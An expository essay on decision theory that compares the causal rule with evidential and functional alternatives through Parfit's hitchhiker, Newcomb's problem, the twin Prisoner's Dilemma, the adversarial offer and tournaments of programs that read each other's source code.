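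Suppose a checkers player means to trade pieces, but her sleeve catches the wrong piece and the resulting advance counts as her move. Her opponent still replies correctly, because he responds to the position on the board, however it came about. Now suppose she means to throw rock against the mind-reader, but a cramp leaves her hand flat. He has prepared paper for the rock she intended, so the round is a tie. His throw depends on the reasoning behind her move, so changing the move without changing that reasoning doesn't affect what he throws.

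Intervening on her action resembles the cramp. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) makes this point about Newcomb's problem, using a graph with separate nodes for the agent's disposition and her action. Applying the causal rule disconnects the action from the disposition. This does no harm at checkers, because her opponent's reply depends on her action. But the mind-reader's throw depends on her disposition, so the calculation misses the connection between her action and the throw.

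### Parfit's hitchhiker

The remaining feature to change is the zero-sum payoffs. Conitzer uses a game in which the agent chooses between up and down and the other player chooses between left and right. Her payoff comes first in each pair:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If she moves first and he sees her move, he answers up with left and down with right. She gets 1 from up and 2 from down, so under the causal rule she plays down. The rule works even though the game isn't zero-sum, because her choice still causes his.

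Suppose instead that he must choose first and relies on an accurate forecast of her choice. His choice no longer depends causally on hers, and up is better for her by 1 whether he has gone left or right. Under the causal rule she plays up. He foresees this and goes left, and she gets 1. If he could have counted on her to play down, she would have got 2. Conitzer notes that telling him she will play down doesn't help, since she would have a reason to go back on her word and he knows it.

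She could do better still if she could commit to a mixed strategy. If she plays down with probability 0.51, he gets 0.51 from going right and 0.49 from going left, so he goes right. Her expected payoff is then 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. In a zero-sum game against a sound opponent, committing gives her no such advantage.

*Parfit's hitchhiker*, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure with higher stakes. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to him. He can't enforce the agreement once they arrive, but he can tell whether she is lying. Yudkowsky and Soares set his accuracy at 99% and the loss from being left behind at the equivalent of $1,000,000.

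Once she is safely in the city, paying costs her $1,000 and gains her nothing, so under the causal rule she should keep the money. But if she understands her own reasoning, she knows in the desert that she won't pay, so her promise to pay is a lie. The driver will probably notice and leave without her.

If his accuracy is the same for honest promises and lies, the two kinds of traveler can expect these results:

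- Someone who would pay loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average.
- Someone who wouldn't pay loses 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average.

The opponent at checkers also based his earlier move on a forecast of the agent's present one. That forecast was harmless because no habit of hers could have made a sound opponent treat her better without harming her at least as much. In the desert, a rescue followed by a payment is better for both the driver and the agent than leaving her to die. He earns $1,000 and she is $999,000 better off, so a habit of paying gives him a reason to rescue her.

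If the cash machine stood at the roadside, the causal rule would work. The driver would watch the hitchhiker withdraw the money and hand it over, and then let her in. Paying would cause the rescue, so she would compare a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000 and pay. LaVictoire's primer makes a similar point about the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where a choice now can influence what the other player does later, so an agent who follows the causal rule need not always defect. Such an agent can therefore cooperate in games that aren't zero-sum, as long as the other player responds to what the agent has actually done.

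A hitchhiker who follows the evidential rule won't pay either. By the time she chooses, she knows she is in the city, so paying would give her no further evidence of rescue and would leave her $1,000 poorer. The adequacy condition from the previous section holds at that point. Among travelers who have reached the city, those who keep the money are exactly $1,000 better off, as the causal calculation predicts. But about 9,900 of every 10,000 travelers who would pay reach the city, compared with only about 100 of every 10,000 who wouldn't. Comparing an agent's options once she is in a situation leaves out how her way of choosing affected her chances of being in it. So people who choose by the causal rule can do badly overall even where the condition holds.

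An agent who follows the causal rule can see all this while she is still in the desert. If she could bind herself to pay, she would, since that would cause the driver to trust her. But if she reaches the city unbound, she should not pay under the same rule. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this inconsistency over time as rational. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a theory is a poor candidate for the correct account of rational choice if its followers should stop using it as soon as they can. Burgess and Joyce can answer that wanting to have been bound doesn't give her a reason to pay, since by then the driver has already decided and nothing she does at the cash machine can change that.

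## How being predicted or copied breaks the method

The mind-reader at rock-paper-scissors and the driver in the desert both acted before the agent did, and both went by how she chooses. A causal graph of such a case needs a node for her *decision procedure*, meaning the reasoning or algorithm that produces her choice. Two routes lead from that node to her payoff:

decision procedure → act → payoff

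decision procedure → forecast, or a copy's act → payoff

Under the causal rule, her intervention cuts the arrow from her procedure to her act but leaves the route from her procedure to the forecast, or to the copy's act, intact. The forecast or the copy's act therefore has the same probability under every option. But in reality her procedure produces both her act and the forecast, so P(K | a) differs from P(K). She also can't inspect the forecast before choosing, whereas she could inspect the checkers board.

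One simple explanation, from *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, is that an agent who follows the causal rule has no model of her own decision function in her causal map. But adding one doesn't help. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) draw graphs in which each decision has a second node for the rule behind it. When an agent applies the causal rule to such a graph, her intervention still cuts the arrow from the rule to the decision. She may know exactly how she makes decisions and how the predictor found out, but she can't use that knowledge when she compares her options.

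### A program that plays against itself

The cleanest case has no predictor. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, have two identical programs play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output, and each has the information that the other is identical. They can't communicate. One program's payoffs are these, and the other's are the mirror image:

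| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the other program cooperates. Under the causal rule, p stays the same whichever option the first program considers:

- Cooperating is worth 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p.
- Defecting is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1.

Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is, so the program defects. The other program runs the same calculation and also defects, so each gets 1. If the calculation had favored cooperating, both would have cooperated and each would have got 2.

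The payoffs of 3 and 0 are impossible because they require the two programs to act differently. Only 2 and 1 can occur. But the argument for defecting relies on comparing 3 with 2 if the other program cooperates, and 1 with 0 if it defects, so each comparison includes an impossible payoff.

Self-knowledge corrects the program's estimate only for the option it takes. A program that can work out that it will defect should set p to 0. It then values defecting at 1, which is what it gets, but it values cooperating at 0, when a program that cooperated in this game would get 2. This error matters because the program chooses by comparing the two values.

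Nate Soares tells the same story with people in the Minding Our Way post, as the *mirror token trade*. Someone clones you and has you play the token trade against your clone. As before, both players end up richer if both give than if both keep. The players' situations differ slightly because one holds a red token and the other a green one, so Soares suggests that a strict reader imagine writing a deterministic program that can't tell red from green and will play against a copy of itself. Soares accepts keeping the token against an ordinary opponent who follows the causal rule, since that opponent surely won't give, but objects that an agent who follows the rule reasons the same way when her opponent is bound to match her.

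The causal rule does give good advice to a programmer who is about to interfere with such a game. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein consider a programmer who can change one program's code after the copying but before it acts. She should make it defect, since her edit can't affect the other copy. If she writes the algorithm before the copying, she should make it cooperate, since both copies will run what she writes. An agent inside the game that follows the causal rule treats its own choice like the late edit. Soares and Fallenstein think the choice is more like writing the algorithm, because the agent's reasoning reaches the same conclusion in both copies.

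They report that many decision theorists nonetheless think it rational to defect against a perfect copy. David Lewis was one of them. His *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) also showed how close this game is to Newcomb's problem, the best-known problem about predictors. In Lewis's version of the game, each of two prisoners may take $1,000, and each gets a further $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves his $1,000 alone. In Newcomb's problem, the agent gets the million if and only if someone predicts that she will leave her own $1,000 alone. A good way to make that prediction is to build a replica of her, put it in a replica of her predicament, and watch what it does. A fellow prisoner who thinks as she does is such a replica. Lewis adds that the prediction can happen before, during or after the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it.

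### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the Princeton mathematician Martin David Kruskal, a mutual friend, told the philosopher Robert Nozick about it in 1963. According to Slate's *Thinking inside the boxes* (2002), they were at a cocktail party, which Nozick later called "the most consequential party I have attended". Nozick discussed the problem in a dissertation and then in a 1969 article, which set off what the *Journal of Philosophy* called "Newcombmania". He observed that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people divide almost evenly over what it is, and many on each side think the other side is just being silly. Professional philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, with 39.0% choosing both boxes and 31.2% choosing one.

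The agent can take only a closed box, or both that box and an open box that holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box. Otherwise, she has left it empty.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

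*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) lists the conditions that Newcomb's problem needs but short versions leave out. The agent must have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the box, because if she did all her thinking beforehand, it might causally affect the prediction. She must also consider the predictor equally reliable whatever she knows about herself, including which way she is leaning, which rules out the tickle defence. Nozick closed another loophole by having the predictor leave the box empty if she expects the agent to choose at random.

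Someone who favors one box reasons from the predictor's record. Taking only the closed box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. In Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), the agent has watched a thousand earlier games in which everyone who took both boxes left with $1,000 and everyone who took one left with $1,000,000. On this view, an agent who builds an elaborate argument for taking both boxes is reasoning their way to a smaller payoff.

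Someone who favors taking both boxes reasons that nothing can now change what is in the closed box. If q is the probability that it holds the million, the closed box is worth q × $1,000,000 and both boxes are worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Yudkowsky also suggests imagining that the closed box has no back and that a friend stands behind it, unable to signal. Whether the friend sees a million dollars or nothing, she knows that the agent will be $1,000 richer for taking both boxes, and if she cares about the agent's wealth she hopes the agent does so. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who defends taking both, accepts that almost everyone who takes one box ends up with a million and that most people who take both leave with $1,000. He still thinks that those who take both choose rationally, because doing so guarantees them $1,000 more than they would otherwise have had.

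One-boxers and two-boxers agree about the statistics but disagree about the value of the option the agent rejects. Suppose she follows the causal rule and knows it. She expects the predictor to have foreseen this, so she sets q at 0.01. She then values taking both boxes at $11,000, which is the true average for people like her. As with the program, her figure for the option she takes is accurate. She values taking one box at $10,000, although the people who do take one box average $990,000. One-boxers think $10,000 is far too low an estimate of what taking one box would bring, while two-boxers think it is correct for someone whose box is probably empty.

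Does the predictor's accuracy settle which kind of case this is? Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, shows that it doesn't, because it matters what the predictor looks at. Sjölander takes the position of a policy-maker who could teach a whole population to follow one decision theory or another, and asks which would leave people richer. Let c be the probability that the predictor expects a person to take both boxes if everyone learns the causal rule, and let e be that probability if everyone learns the evidential rule. Assume that people's beliefs are accurate, and that the evidential rule leads them to take one box. The average winnings are then:

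- Causal rule: $1,000 + (1 − c) × $1,000,000
- Evidential rule: (1 − e) × $1,000,000

The causal rule does better if c − e is less than $1,000 ÷ $1,000,000 = 0.001. Suppose the predictor goes only by people's age, sex and education, which have so far been good guides to how people reason. Teaching everyone the causal rule then changes what they do but not what she predicts, so c equals e and the causal rule leaves people $1,000 better off on average. Her predictions would also become less accurate, because they wouldn't take the teaching into account.

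If she instead studies something that the decision theory affects, such as eye movements or neural activity, the lesson affects her forecasts. If she is 99% accurate under either rule, c is 0.99, e is 0.01, and the causal rule leaves people $979,000 worse off. Two predictors with the same record today could therefore give the policy-maker opposite reasons. Which reason applies depends on whether the second route in the graph starts at the decision procedure or at something further back that is only correlated with it.

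A defender of taking both boxes can accept Sjölander's ranking, because it compares ways of choosing that people adopt before the forecast, while the defender is asking what to take afterwards.

### Buying a box at an expected loss

An agent who follows the causal rule does worse than other people in Newcomb's problem, but she still leaves with at least $1,000. Her defenders can say that she made the best of a bad situation and that the predictor had arranged prizes for irrational people. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a harder case, the *adversarial offer*, in which such an agent could walk away without losing anything but instead hands money to someone else.

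A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy at most one. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe her prediction has a 0.75 probability of being right, and he cannot randomize his choice in a way she can't predict.

| Seller expected him to buy | Money in box 1 | Money in box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | $0 | $3 |
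| Box 2 | $3 | $0 |
| Neither | $3 | $3 |

Whichever box he buys, it contains $3 only if she was wrong about him, which has a probability of 0.25. On average he gets 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 for his dollar, so he loses 25 cents. Under the evidential rule he should keep his dollar.

Under the causal rule, he must use the probabilities he assigns to the boxes' contents before taking his own choice into account. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the probabilities that she expected him to buy box 1, box 2 or neither. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 2p₀ + p₁ + p₂, which equals 1 + p₀ because p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1. The total is therefore at least 1, so at least one box has a probability of 0.5 or more of containing money, whatever he believes about the seller. He buys that box, because he calculates that buying it is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50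 and refusing is worth nothing.

The arithmetic is similar to that of the rock-paper-scissors bet, where some throw always looked profitable, but here the predictor is wrong a quarter of the time. Even a seller who predicted only slightly better than chance could profit by adjusting the amount in the boxes. The buyer also understands the deal. Once he has paid, he can treat his purchase as evidence, and he then agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty and worth 75 cents on average.

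Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this into a certain loss by adding an earlier step. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that for 20 cents she will cancel the offer, and she doesn't try to predict whether he will pay. He could refuse on both days and lose nothing. But he can't bind himself on Monday to refuse on Tuesday, and he knows that if the offer stands, he will follow the causal rule, buy a box and lose an average of 25 cents. So under the causal rule he should pay the 20 cents on Monday.

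The buyer thus values Tuesday's purchase differently on Monday and Tuesday, even though he learns nothing about the boxes in between. On Monday, the purchase is an event he can forecast, and he values it at −$0.25, as any onlooker would. On Tuesday, it is an option he is considering, so he treats it as independent of the procedure that produces his choice and values it at $0.50 or more.

The buyer could avoid losing money by tossing a coin that the seller couldn't predict. If he used it to pick a box, he would find money half the time and make an average profit of 50 cents. But the causal rule gives him no positive reason to use the coin, just as it gave the rock-paper-scissors player none to roll her die. If the seller can see whether he tosses a coin, she can also deter him by emptying both boxes when he does. Tossing the coin then causes a loss, so under the causal rule he won't toss it,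 and he goes back to picking a box by deliberation and losing money.

Oesterheld and Conitzer list the replies available to a supporter of causal decision theory. Supporters might deny that anyone could make such an offer, say it is irrelevant to what is rational, or defend the purchase. They might also look for a modified causal theory that refuses the offer but still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Otherwise, they have to give up the core of the theory.

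The buyer at least has a good option that he fails to take. In *Death in Damascus*, which Gibbard and Harper brought into decision theory, each choice is a reason to make the other one. Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow, and he has already chosen a city by perfectly predicting where she will be. In the version in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, she values her life at $1,000 and can flee to Aleppo for $1. If she is 90% sure that she will stay, she thinks Death is 90% likely to be in Damascus, so she values staying at $100 and fleeing at $899. But once she leans towards fleeing, she has to expect Death in Aleppo, and staying looks better. James Joyce's solution is for her to adjust her beliefs until the options tie, which happens when she is 50.05% sure of staying, and she may then do either. She dies whichever she chooses, and fleeing also costs her $1. Yudkowsky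 and Soares add the offer of a truly random coin, which Death can't predict and which would give her a real 50% chance of survival. The causal rule tells her not to pay for it, because at the tie she already values each city at $499.50, as if she had about a 50% chance of surviving without the coin.

### Causing, being evidence for, and computing the same thing

Critics of the causal rule need to explain why an agent should respond to a copy or a predictor without also giving up smoking because of a lesion. Nozick, who favored taking both boxes, put this challenge to people who take one. He described other cases in which the better act is a sign of bad news but doesn't cause it, and people still choose that act. He asked how Newcomb's problem differs from these cases.

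Yudkowsky and Soares answer by separating relations that all make one thing a clue to another, and most of their examples involve calculators.

A scribe watches a calculator and writes down whatever it shows. The display causes what she writes, so if it had shown a different number, she would have written a different number.

In an example from Yudkowsky's earlier work, 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10% of those who don't. But a gene causes both the chewing and the abscesses, and the gum itself protects against abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers die and 99% of the others. Among people without it, 8% of chewers die and 11% of the others. Chewing is strong evidence that someone has the gene, but a chewer who had abstained would have had the same genes and a worse chance of survival.

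Two events are *logically dependent* when they are outputs of the same computation or of related ones. Suppose two working calculators on opposite sides of the world each add 6288 and 1048. Anyone who sees one of them show 7336 can be fairly sure that the other does too, although neither affects the other. The displays match because both calculators compute the same sum, which makes this link different from the one between a habit and a gene. Yudkowsky and Soares call it *subjunctive dependence* and count causal dependence as a special case.

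Under the evidential rule, an agent takes all of these links into account. Under the causal rule, she takes only the first kind, so she chews the gum and also defects against her copy. Critics such as Yudkowsky and Soares want her to count causal and logical links and ignore the merely statistical ones. She would then chew the gum and cooperate with her copy. (Their functional decision theory is meant to do this.)

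In a physical causal graph, logical dependence looks like a common cause. Two copies of a program come from one piece of source code, just as the gum habit and the abscesses come from one gene, so a defender might object that there is no difference between the two cases. MacDermott and colleagues draw the twin game with the source code as a common cause of both programs' policies. If the agent intervenes on what her own machine compiled from that code, the twin's policy doesn't change, and she defects. To make the twin's policy follow from hers, they have to read the intervention as a change to how the code compiles everywhere. They call the graph with this reading *logical-causal* to distinguish it from Pearl's.

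Yudkowsky and Soares reply with the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the universe, one built by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. Their displays would still match, and we wouldn't explain the match by a shared history. The example is persuasive about arithmetic, but it is less clear how far it carries over to decisions. We usually expect two agents to choose alike because one is a copy of the other or has studied it, and those are causal facts.

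Yudkowsky also separates the cases in a way that doesn't depend on any view about the nature of computation. Suppose an agent who follows the causal rule can make a binding resolution before the predictor examines her. She would resolve to take one box, since that would cause the predictor to put in the million. She would see no point in resolving never to chew gum, because that wouldn't change her genes. She therefore treats the two cases differently if she can act early enough, although Gibbard and Harper had described Newcomb's problem as having the same structure as a case of the gum type. Sjölander's policy-maker finds the same difference, because teaching people a new decision theory can change a predictor's forecast but not anyone's genes.

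This answers Nozick's question by identifying a real difference between the cases, but it doesn't prove that the difference should matter to someone who can no longer bind herself.

### The charge that the causal rule relies on an impossible world

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine stopping an agent as he leaves Newcomb's problem with his $1,000. The predictor in this version is perfect, and the agent knows this. They ask him what would have happened if he had taken one box. Following the causal rule, he imagines changing his act while the closed box stays empty, so he answers that he would have left with nothing, which would mean that the perfect predictor had made a mistake. They conclude that an agent following the causal rule imagines breaking too many of the correlations between his act and the world, while one following the evidential rule goes wrong because she can't imagine breaking them.

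For the game between identical programs, the argument runs as follows:

1. To evaluate an option, an agent works out what would happen if she took it.
2. Her copy runs the same procedure on the same input, so the two outputs must match.
3. Under the causal rule, she changes her own output and keeps the copy's as it was.
4. So for at least one of her options, she evaluates a situation in which the outputs differ, and that situation is impossible.
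5. **Disputed:** when she works out what would happen if she chose differently, she should also change whatever must match her choice, even if her choice doesn't cause it.
6. So the causal rule gives her the wrong value for at least one option.

Defenders can accept the first four steps but reject the fifth, because they think that if she chose differently, the only other things that would be different are those her choice would bring about. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) states the assumption behind this view: a free decision is counterfactually independent of anything that isn't in its future. The closed box was full or empty before she decided, so the probability that it would be full if she took one box is just the probability that it is full.

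Lewis thought it rational to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma however alike the two prisoners are, and however certain they are that they will decide alike. He argued that neither prisoner's choice affects what the other does, so each is better off defecting. He already granted that their acts may be bound to match, so pointing this out doesn't refute him.

A defender can also argue that some of the supposed problems for causal decision theory are really problems for our theories of subjunctive supposition, which say what to hold fixed when we suppose that something had gone differently. Gallow makes this argument in *Decision and foreknowledge*, which discusses agents who know in advance what their choice will lead to. If the argument extends to copies, an agent could keep the causal rule but would still need a better account of "what would happen if".

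The critics' own approach also involves an impossible situation. Suppose the program in fact defects. Given its code and its input, it could no more have cooperated than 6288 and 1048 could have added up to something else. It is then also impossible for both copies to cooperate, yet the critics want the program to consider that situation. Soares and Fallenstein call a statement about what would follow if something logically impossible were true a *counterpossible*, and they acknowledge that they know of no formal method of evaluating counterpossibles that would suit decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of them the main drawback of their own theory compared with the causal one.

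So the critics can't object to a situation just because it is impossible. They have to explain why one kind of impossible situation is a better guide than another, and they can point to the information the program has before it finishes calculating. At that stage, it has the information that the two outputs match, but not what its own output is. Given that information, both programs may cooperate or both may defect, but one can't cooperate while the other defects.

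Defenders can point out that a split is physically possible, since a stray cosmic ray might flip the output of one machine and leave the other alone. The causal rule's figures would be right for such an event. They would also be right for an experiment that MacDermott and colleagues use to explain how one could measure the quantities the rule needs. An outsider finds people similar to the agent and assigns each of them an act at random, in a way that no predictor could have foreseen. In Newcomb's problem, the people assigned both boxes would get $1,000 more on average than those assigned one. The causal calculation correctly describes what happens to people whose acts come from outside their own reasoning. Critics reply that a deliberating agent isn't one of those people. In Soares and Fallenstein's view, she should vary the output of her algorithm and not the output of her hardware.

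The charge of impossibility strictly applies only to perfect copies and perfect predictors. The seller in the adversarial offer is wrong a quarter of the time, so a buyer who imagines finding $3 in his box is imagining something that sometimes happens. If he is making a mistake, it is overestimating how often this happens. He gives at least one of the boxes a probability of 50% or more of containing money if he buys it, but the box he buys contains money only 25% of the time.

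## The causal rule as a program playing other programs

Defenders and critics of the causal rule disagree about whether a copy's choice is independent of the agent's own. When the agents are people, it is hard to say exactly what "independent" means. In his 2012 series *Decision Theories*, LaVictoire avoids this difficulty by replacing the agents with computer programs whose reasoning is written out in full.

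### The tournament

A programmer enters one program in a tournament. In each round it plays another program in a game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the payoffs depend only on the two outputs. Before choosing, each program receives the source code of its opponent and of the game. Programs keep no memory between rounds and can't rewrite themselves, but each has a private source of randomness.

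Many of the other entrants are also trying to win prizes. The organizers add special programs, such as one that always cooperates and one that acts as the predictor in Newcomb's problem. They may also add exact copies of the programmer's entry, but she doesn't receive the copies' winnings. She wants the highest expected payoff per round.

Call her program X and its opponent Y. Y's output is independent of X's reasoning if it stays the same no matter which program replaces X everywhere X appears in the round: as her entry, in the text that Y reads, and in Y itself if Y is a copy of X. A program that always throws rock passes this *swap test*, but a copy of X fails it, as does a predictor that reads X's code.

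X also needs a way to work out what Y will do. LaVictoire gives it an *inference module*, which answers "true", "false" or "unknown" and is never wrong. An automated theorem prover with a time limit is one example. Against the program that always throws rock, X can deduce Y's throw and play paper, which earns more than mixing the three throws evenly.

No module can deduce the output of every program. The standard counterexample is a program that runs the module on itself and then does the opposite of whatever the module deduces. Two programs that each try to deduce the other's output may run into the same difficulty. X therefore needs a fallback for when deduction fails, and LaVictoire suggests a Nash equilibrium strategy.

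### How a valid proof can cost $9

The most obvious design is what LaVictoire calls *naive decision theory*:

1. For each option x, try to prove a statement of the form "if X outputs x, then the payoff is u".
2. If this works for every option, output the one with the highest proven payoff.
3. Otherwise, play a Nash equilibrium strategy.

Suppose there is no opponent, and X gets $1 for outputting a and $10 for outputting b. X should prove "if X outputs a, the payoff is $1" and "if X outputs b, the payoff is $10", and then output b. But X could also do the following:

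1. Prove "X outputs a".
2. Prove "if X outputs a, the payoff is $1".
3. Prove "if X outputs b, the payoff is $0".
4. Output a.

The third line looks false, but in formal logic "if P then Q" counts as true whenever P is false. Since X does output a, "X outputs b" is false, and anything follows from it. LaVictoire calls such a statement a *spurious counterfactual*, which is logically true but useless as a guide to what X would have earned from the other option. X can prove one only about an option that it doesn't take.

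X can start on the bad chain even if its theorem prover has no faults, although X's action appears in the chain's first line before X has taken it. Vladimir Slepnev showed this in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (UDT is updateless decision theory, a rival to the causal rule). His construction relies on *Löb's theorem*, a 1955 result in mathematical logic about formal systems such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S itself.

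In Slepnev's example, the agent gets 5 if it takes action 1 and 10 if it takes any other action. A separate program searches for a proof and passes what it finds to the agent. The agent checks the proof and, if it validly shows that some action is best, takes that action. The program searches only for a proof of S, the statement "if the agent takes action 1 it gets 5, and if it doesn't, it gets at most 5".

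Suppose S is provable. The search program then finds a proof, and the agent accepts it, takes action 1 and gets 5. This makes the first half of S true, and the second half is true because its condition is false. So if S is provable, S is true. The formal system can prove this implication too, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S. The search program finds the proof, and the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10.

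Slepnev's search program is malicious, but he points out that a designer could build a bad one by accident. Suppose the game runs a long calculation before it pays out the 10. The genuine proof that the other action is better has to work through that calculation, which makes it long, while the spurious proof can skip it and stay short. A search that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious one first.

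The easy repairs don't work. X can't just avoid proving statements about its own output, because a statement that appears to be only about numbers may encode one about that output, and no program can recognize every such encoding. X could instead prove only what Y would output in response to each x, then look up the payoffs in a table. This is safer, but X must get the table from a source it can trust, and it may still defect against its own copy because of a spurious proof about what the copy would do.

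### Repair by substitution

In LaVictoire's solution, X takes the game's code, replaces the two programs' outputs with a chosen pair of values, and runs the calculation, instead of asking what would follow if X output a. In the one-player game, substituting a gives $1 and substituting b gives $10. Neither result assumes anything about what X will do, so there is no false condition from which to derive a spurious proof.

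With this change, the causal rule becomes an algorithm:

1. Work out the payoff for every pair of outputs by substitution.
2. Try to deduce Y's output from the code.
3. If this succeeds, output the best reply to it.
4. If it fails, play a Nash equilibrium strategy.

Y's output corresponds to K in the causal formula. Y may have examined X's code, and X takes this into account in step 2. But in step 3, X compares its options as if Y had examined an unrelated program, so it treats Y's output as unaffected by its own, just as in an intervention.

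LaVictoire states that the algorithm is optimal in two kinds of game. In one, X can deduce Y's output, which doesn't depend on X's code. If Y outputs y against every program, any entry that outputs x earns u(x, y). X picks the x that maximizes u(x, y), so no other entry could earn more.

The other case is a two-player zero-sum game. X's equilibrium strategy is as safe here as the even mixture was at rock-paper-scissors, since an opponent that reads X's code learns the probabilities but not the private random numbers. If X instead deduces Y's output and plays the best reply to it, X still earns at least the amount its equilibrium strategy guarantees, because every strategy Y could play has a reply that earns at least that much. No entry can earn more than that amount against a sound opponent.

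For other games, LaVictoire states a weaker guarantee. If X gets less than its payoff in the Nash equilibrium that is worst for X, then Y gets no more than its own payoff in that equilibrium, so an opponent may be able to hurt X but can't profit by doing so.

These guarantees don't cover opponents whose choices depend on something besides the outputs. For example, a program could cooperate only with entries that provably follow the causal rule, and X would do very well against it. LaVictoire excludes such cases as unfair because the program isn't designed to maximize its own payoff.

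Even in fair games, the algorithm loses when Y fails the swap test. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, X defects against its own copy and gets 1 instead of the 2 from mutual cooperation, like the identical programs in the previous section. LaVictoire also writes Newcomb's problem as a game between programs, with payoffs of 100 for the full closed box and 1 for the open box. The predictor fills the closed box only if it can deduce that its opponent will take only that box. X takes both boxes and gets 1, while a program that always takes only the closed box gets 100.

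The mistake, if it is one, happens between steps 2 and 3. X deduces Y's output using X's actual code, and then compares outputs that this code doesn't produce. A program that produced one of those other outputs would have had different code, and Y would have read that code instead. This can make a large difference, but only if Y fails the swap test.

One commenter objected that programs with access to each other's code are playing some kind of "Meta-Dilemma" rather than the Prisoner's Dilemma. That fairly describes the programmers' situation. Like the programmer who writes an algorithm before it is copied, they may have good reason, by the causal rule itself, not to enter a program that follows that rule.

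### Programs that recognize themselves

The simplest program that beats the causal algorithm cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. LaVictoire calls it *CliqueBot*. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described such a program in the 1980s, and in 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz used it to illustrate *program equilibrium*, a set of programs, one from each author, in which no author can gain by changing only their own program.

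If both players submit CliqueBot, the programs cooperate and each player gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces an opponent that defects and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when the players choose programs, although it is not one when they choose acts.

But CliqueBot's test is fragile. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, imagine two charitable funds with $10,000 each. Each fund values a dollar spent on global warming at 2 units and a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both give to global warming, each gets 40,000 units, and if both clean their own streets, each gets 30,000. If only one gives to global warming, it gets 20,000 and the other gets 50,000. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If AI systems manage the funds, each system may well contain code about its own town,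 so the two would fail CliqueBot's test even if they reasoned in exactly the same way.

A program could instead simulate its opponent and copy what it does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld's program *εGroundedFairBot* avoids this by cooperating outright with a probability of 1% and simulating and copying the opponent otherwise. When it meets itself, the chain of simulations stops after 100 programs on average, the last one cooperates, and all the others copy it. A program that always defects against it gets 3 with a probability of 1% and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.02, while one that always cooperates gets 2.

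### Programs that look for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that, like the naive program, works by proving what its options lead to, but searches in a different order. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks each action in turn to see whether Peano Arithmetic proves "if the agent takes this action, it gets this outcome". It takes the first action for which there is a proof.

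Against an identical copy, the agent first looks for a proof that either cooperating or defecting leads to the outcome worth 3. No such proof exists, so it moves on to the outcome worth 2, finds a proof that cooperating leads to it, and cooperates. The agent doesn't need to be told where its copy is, because a proof about the whole game already takes the copy into account.

The order of the search protects the agent from spurious proofs, which concern only actions that a program doesn't take. This agent takes the first action for which it finds a proof, so the condition in that proof is true and the outcome it specifies follows. Soares and Fallenstein credit the full argument to Benson-Tilsen (2014).

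The protection disappears when the same procedure evaluates another program. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that always outputs "low", which earns 1, although "medium" would earn 2 and "high" would earn 3. Since this program provably never outputs "medium", Peano Arithmetic proves that if it does, it gets 3. The procedure may therefore name "medium" as the best option. The agent is also only a definition of good choice, because no real computer could search infinitely many candidate proofs.

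In the third part of the series, LaVictoire attempted a general replacement for the causal algorithm. The new program, X, looks for the most favorable deal that Y would accept from a simpler program, checks that Y will treat X the same way, and then keeps its side of the deal. LaVictoire later warned that the main result is flawed as written, though it can be repaired. One gap is that X may stop searching before it finds a proof that Y will cooperate, even if one exists.

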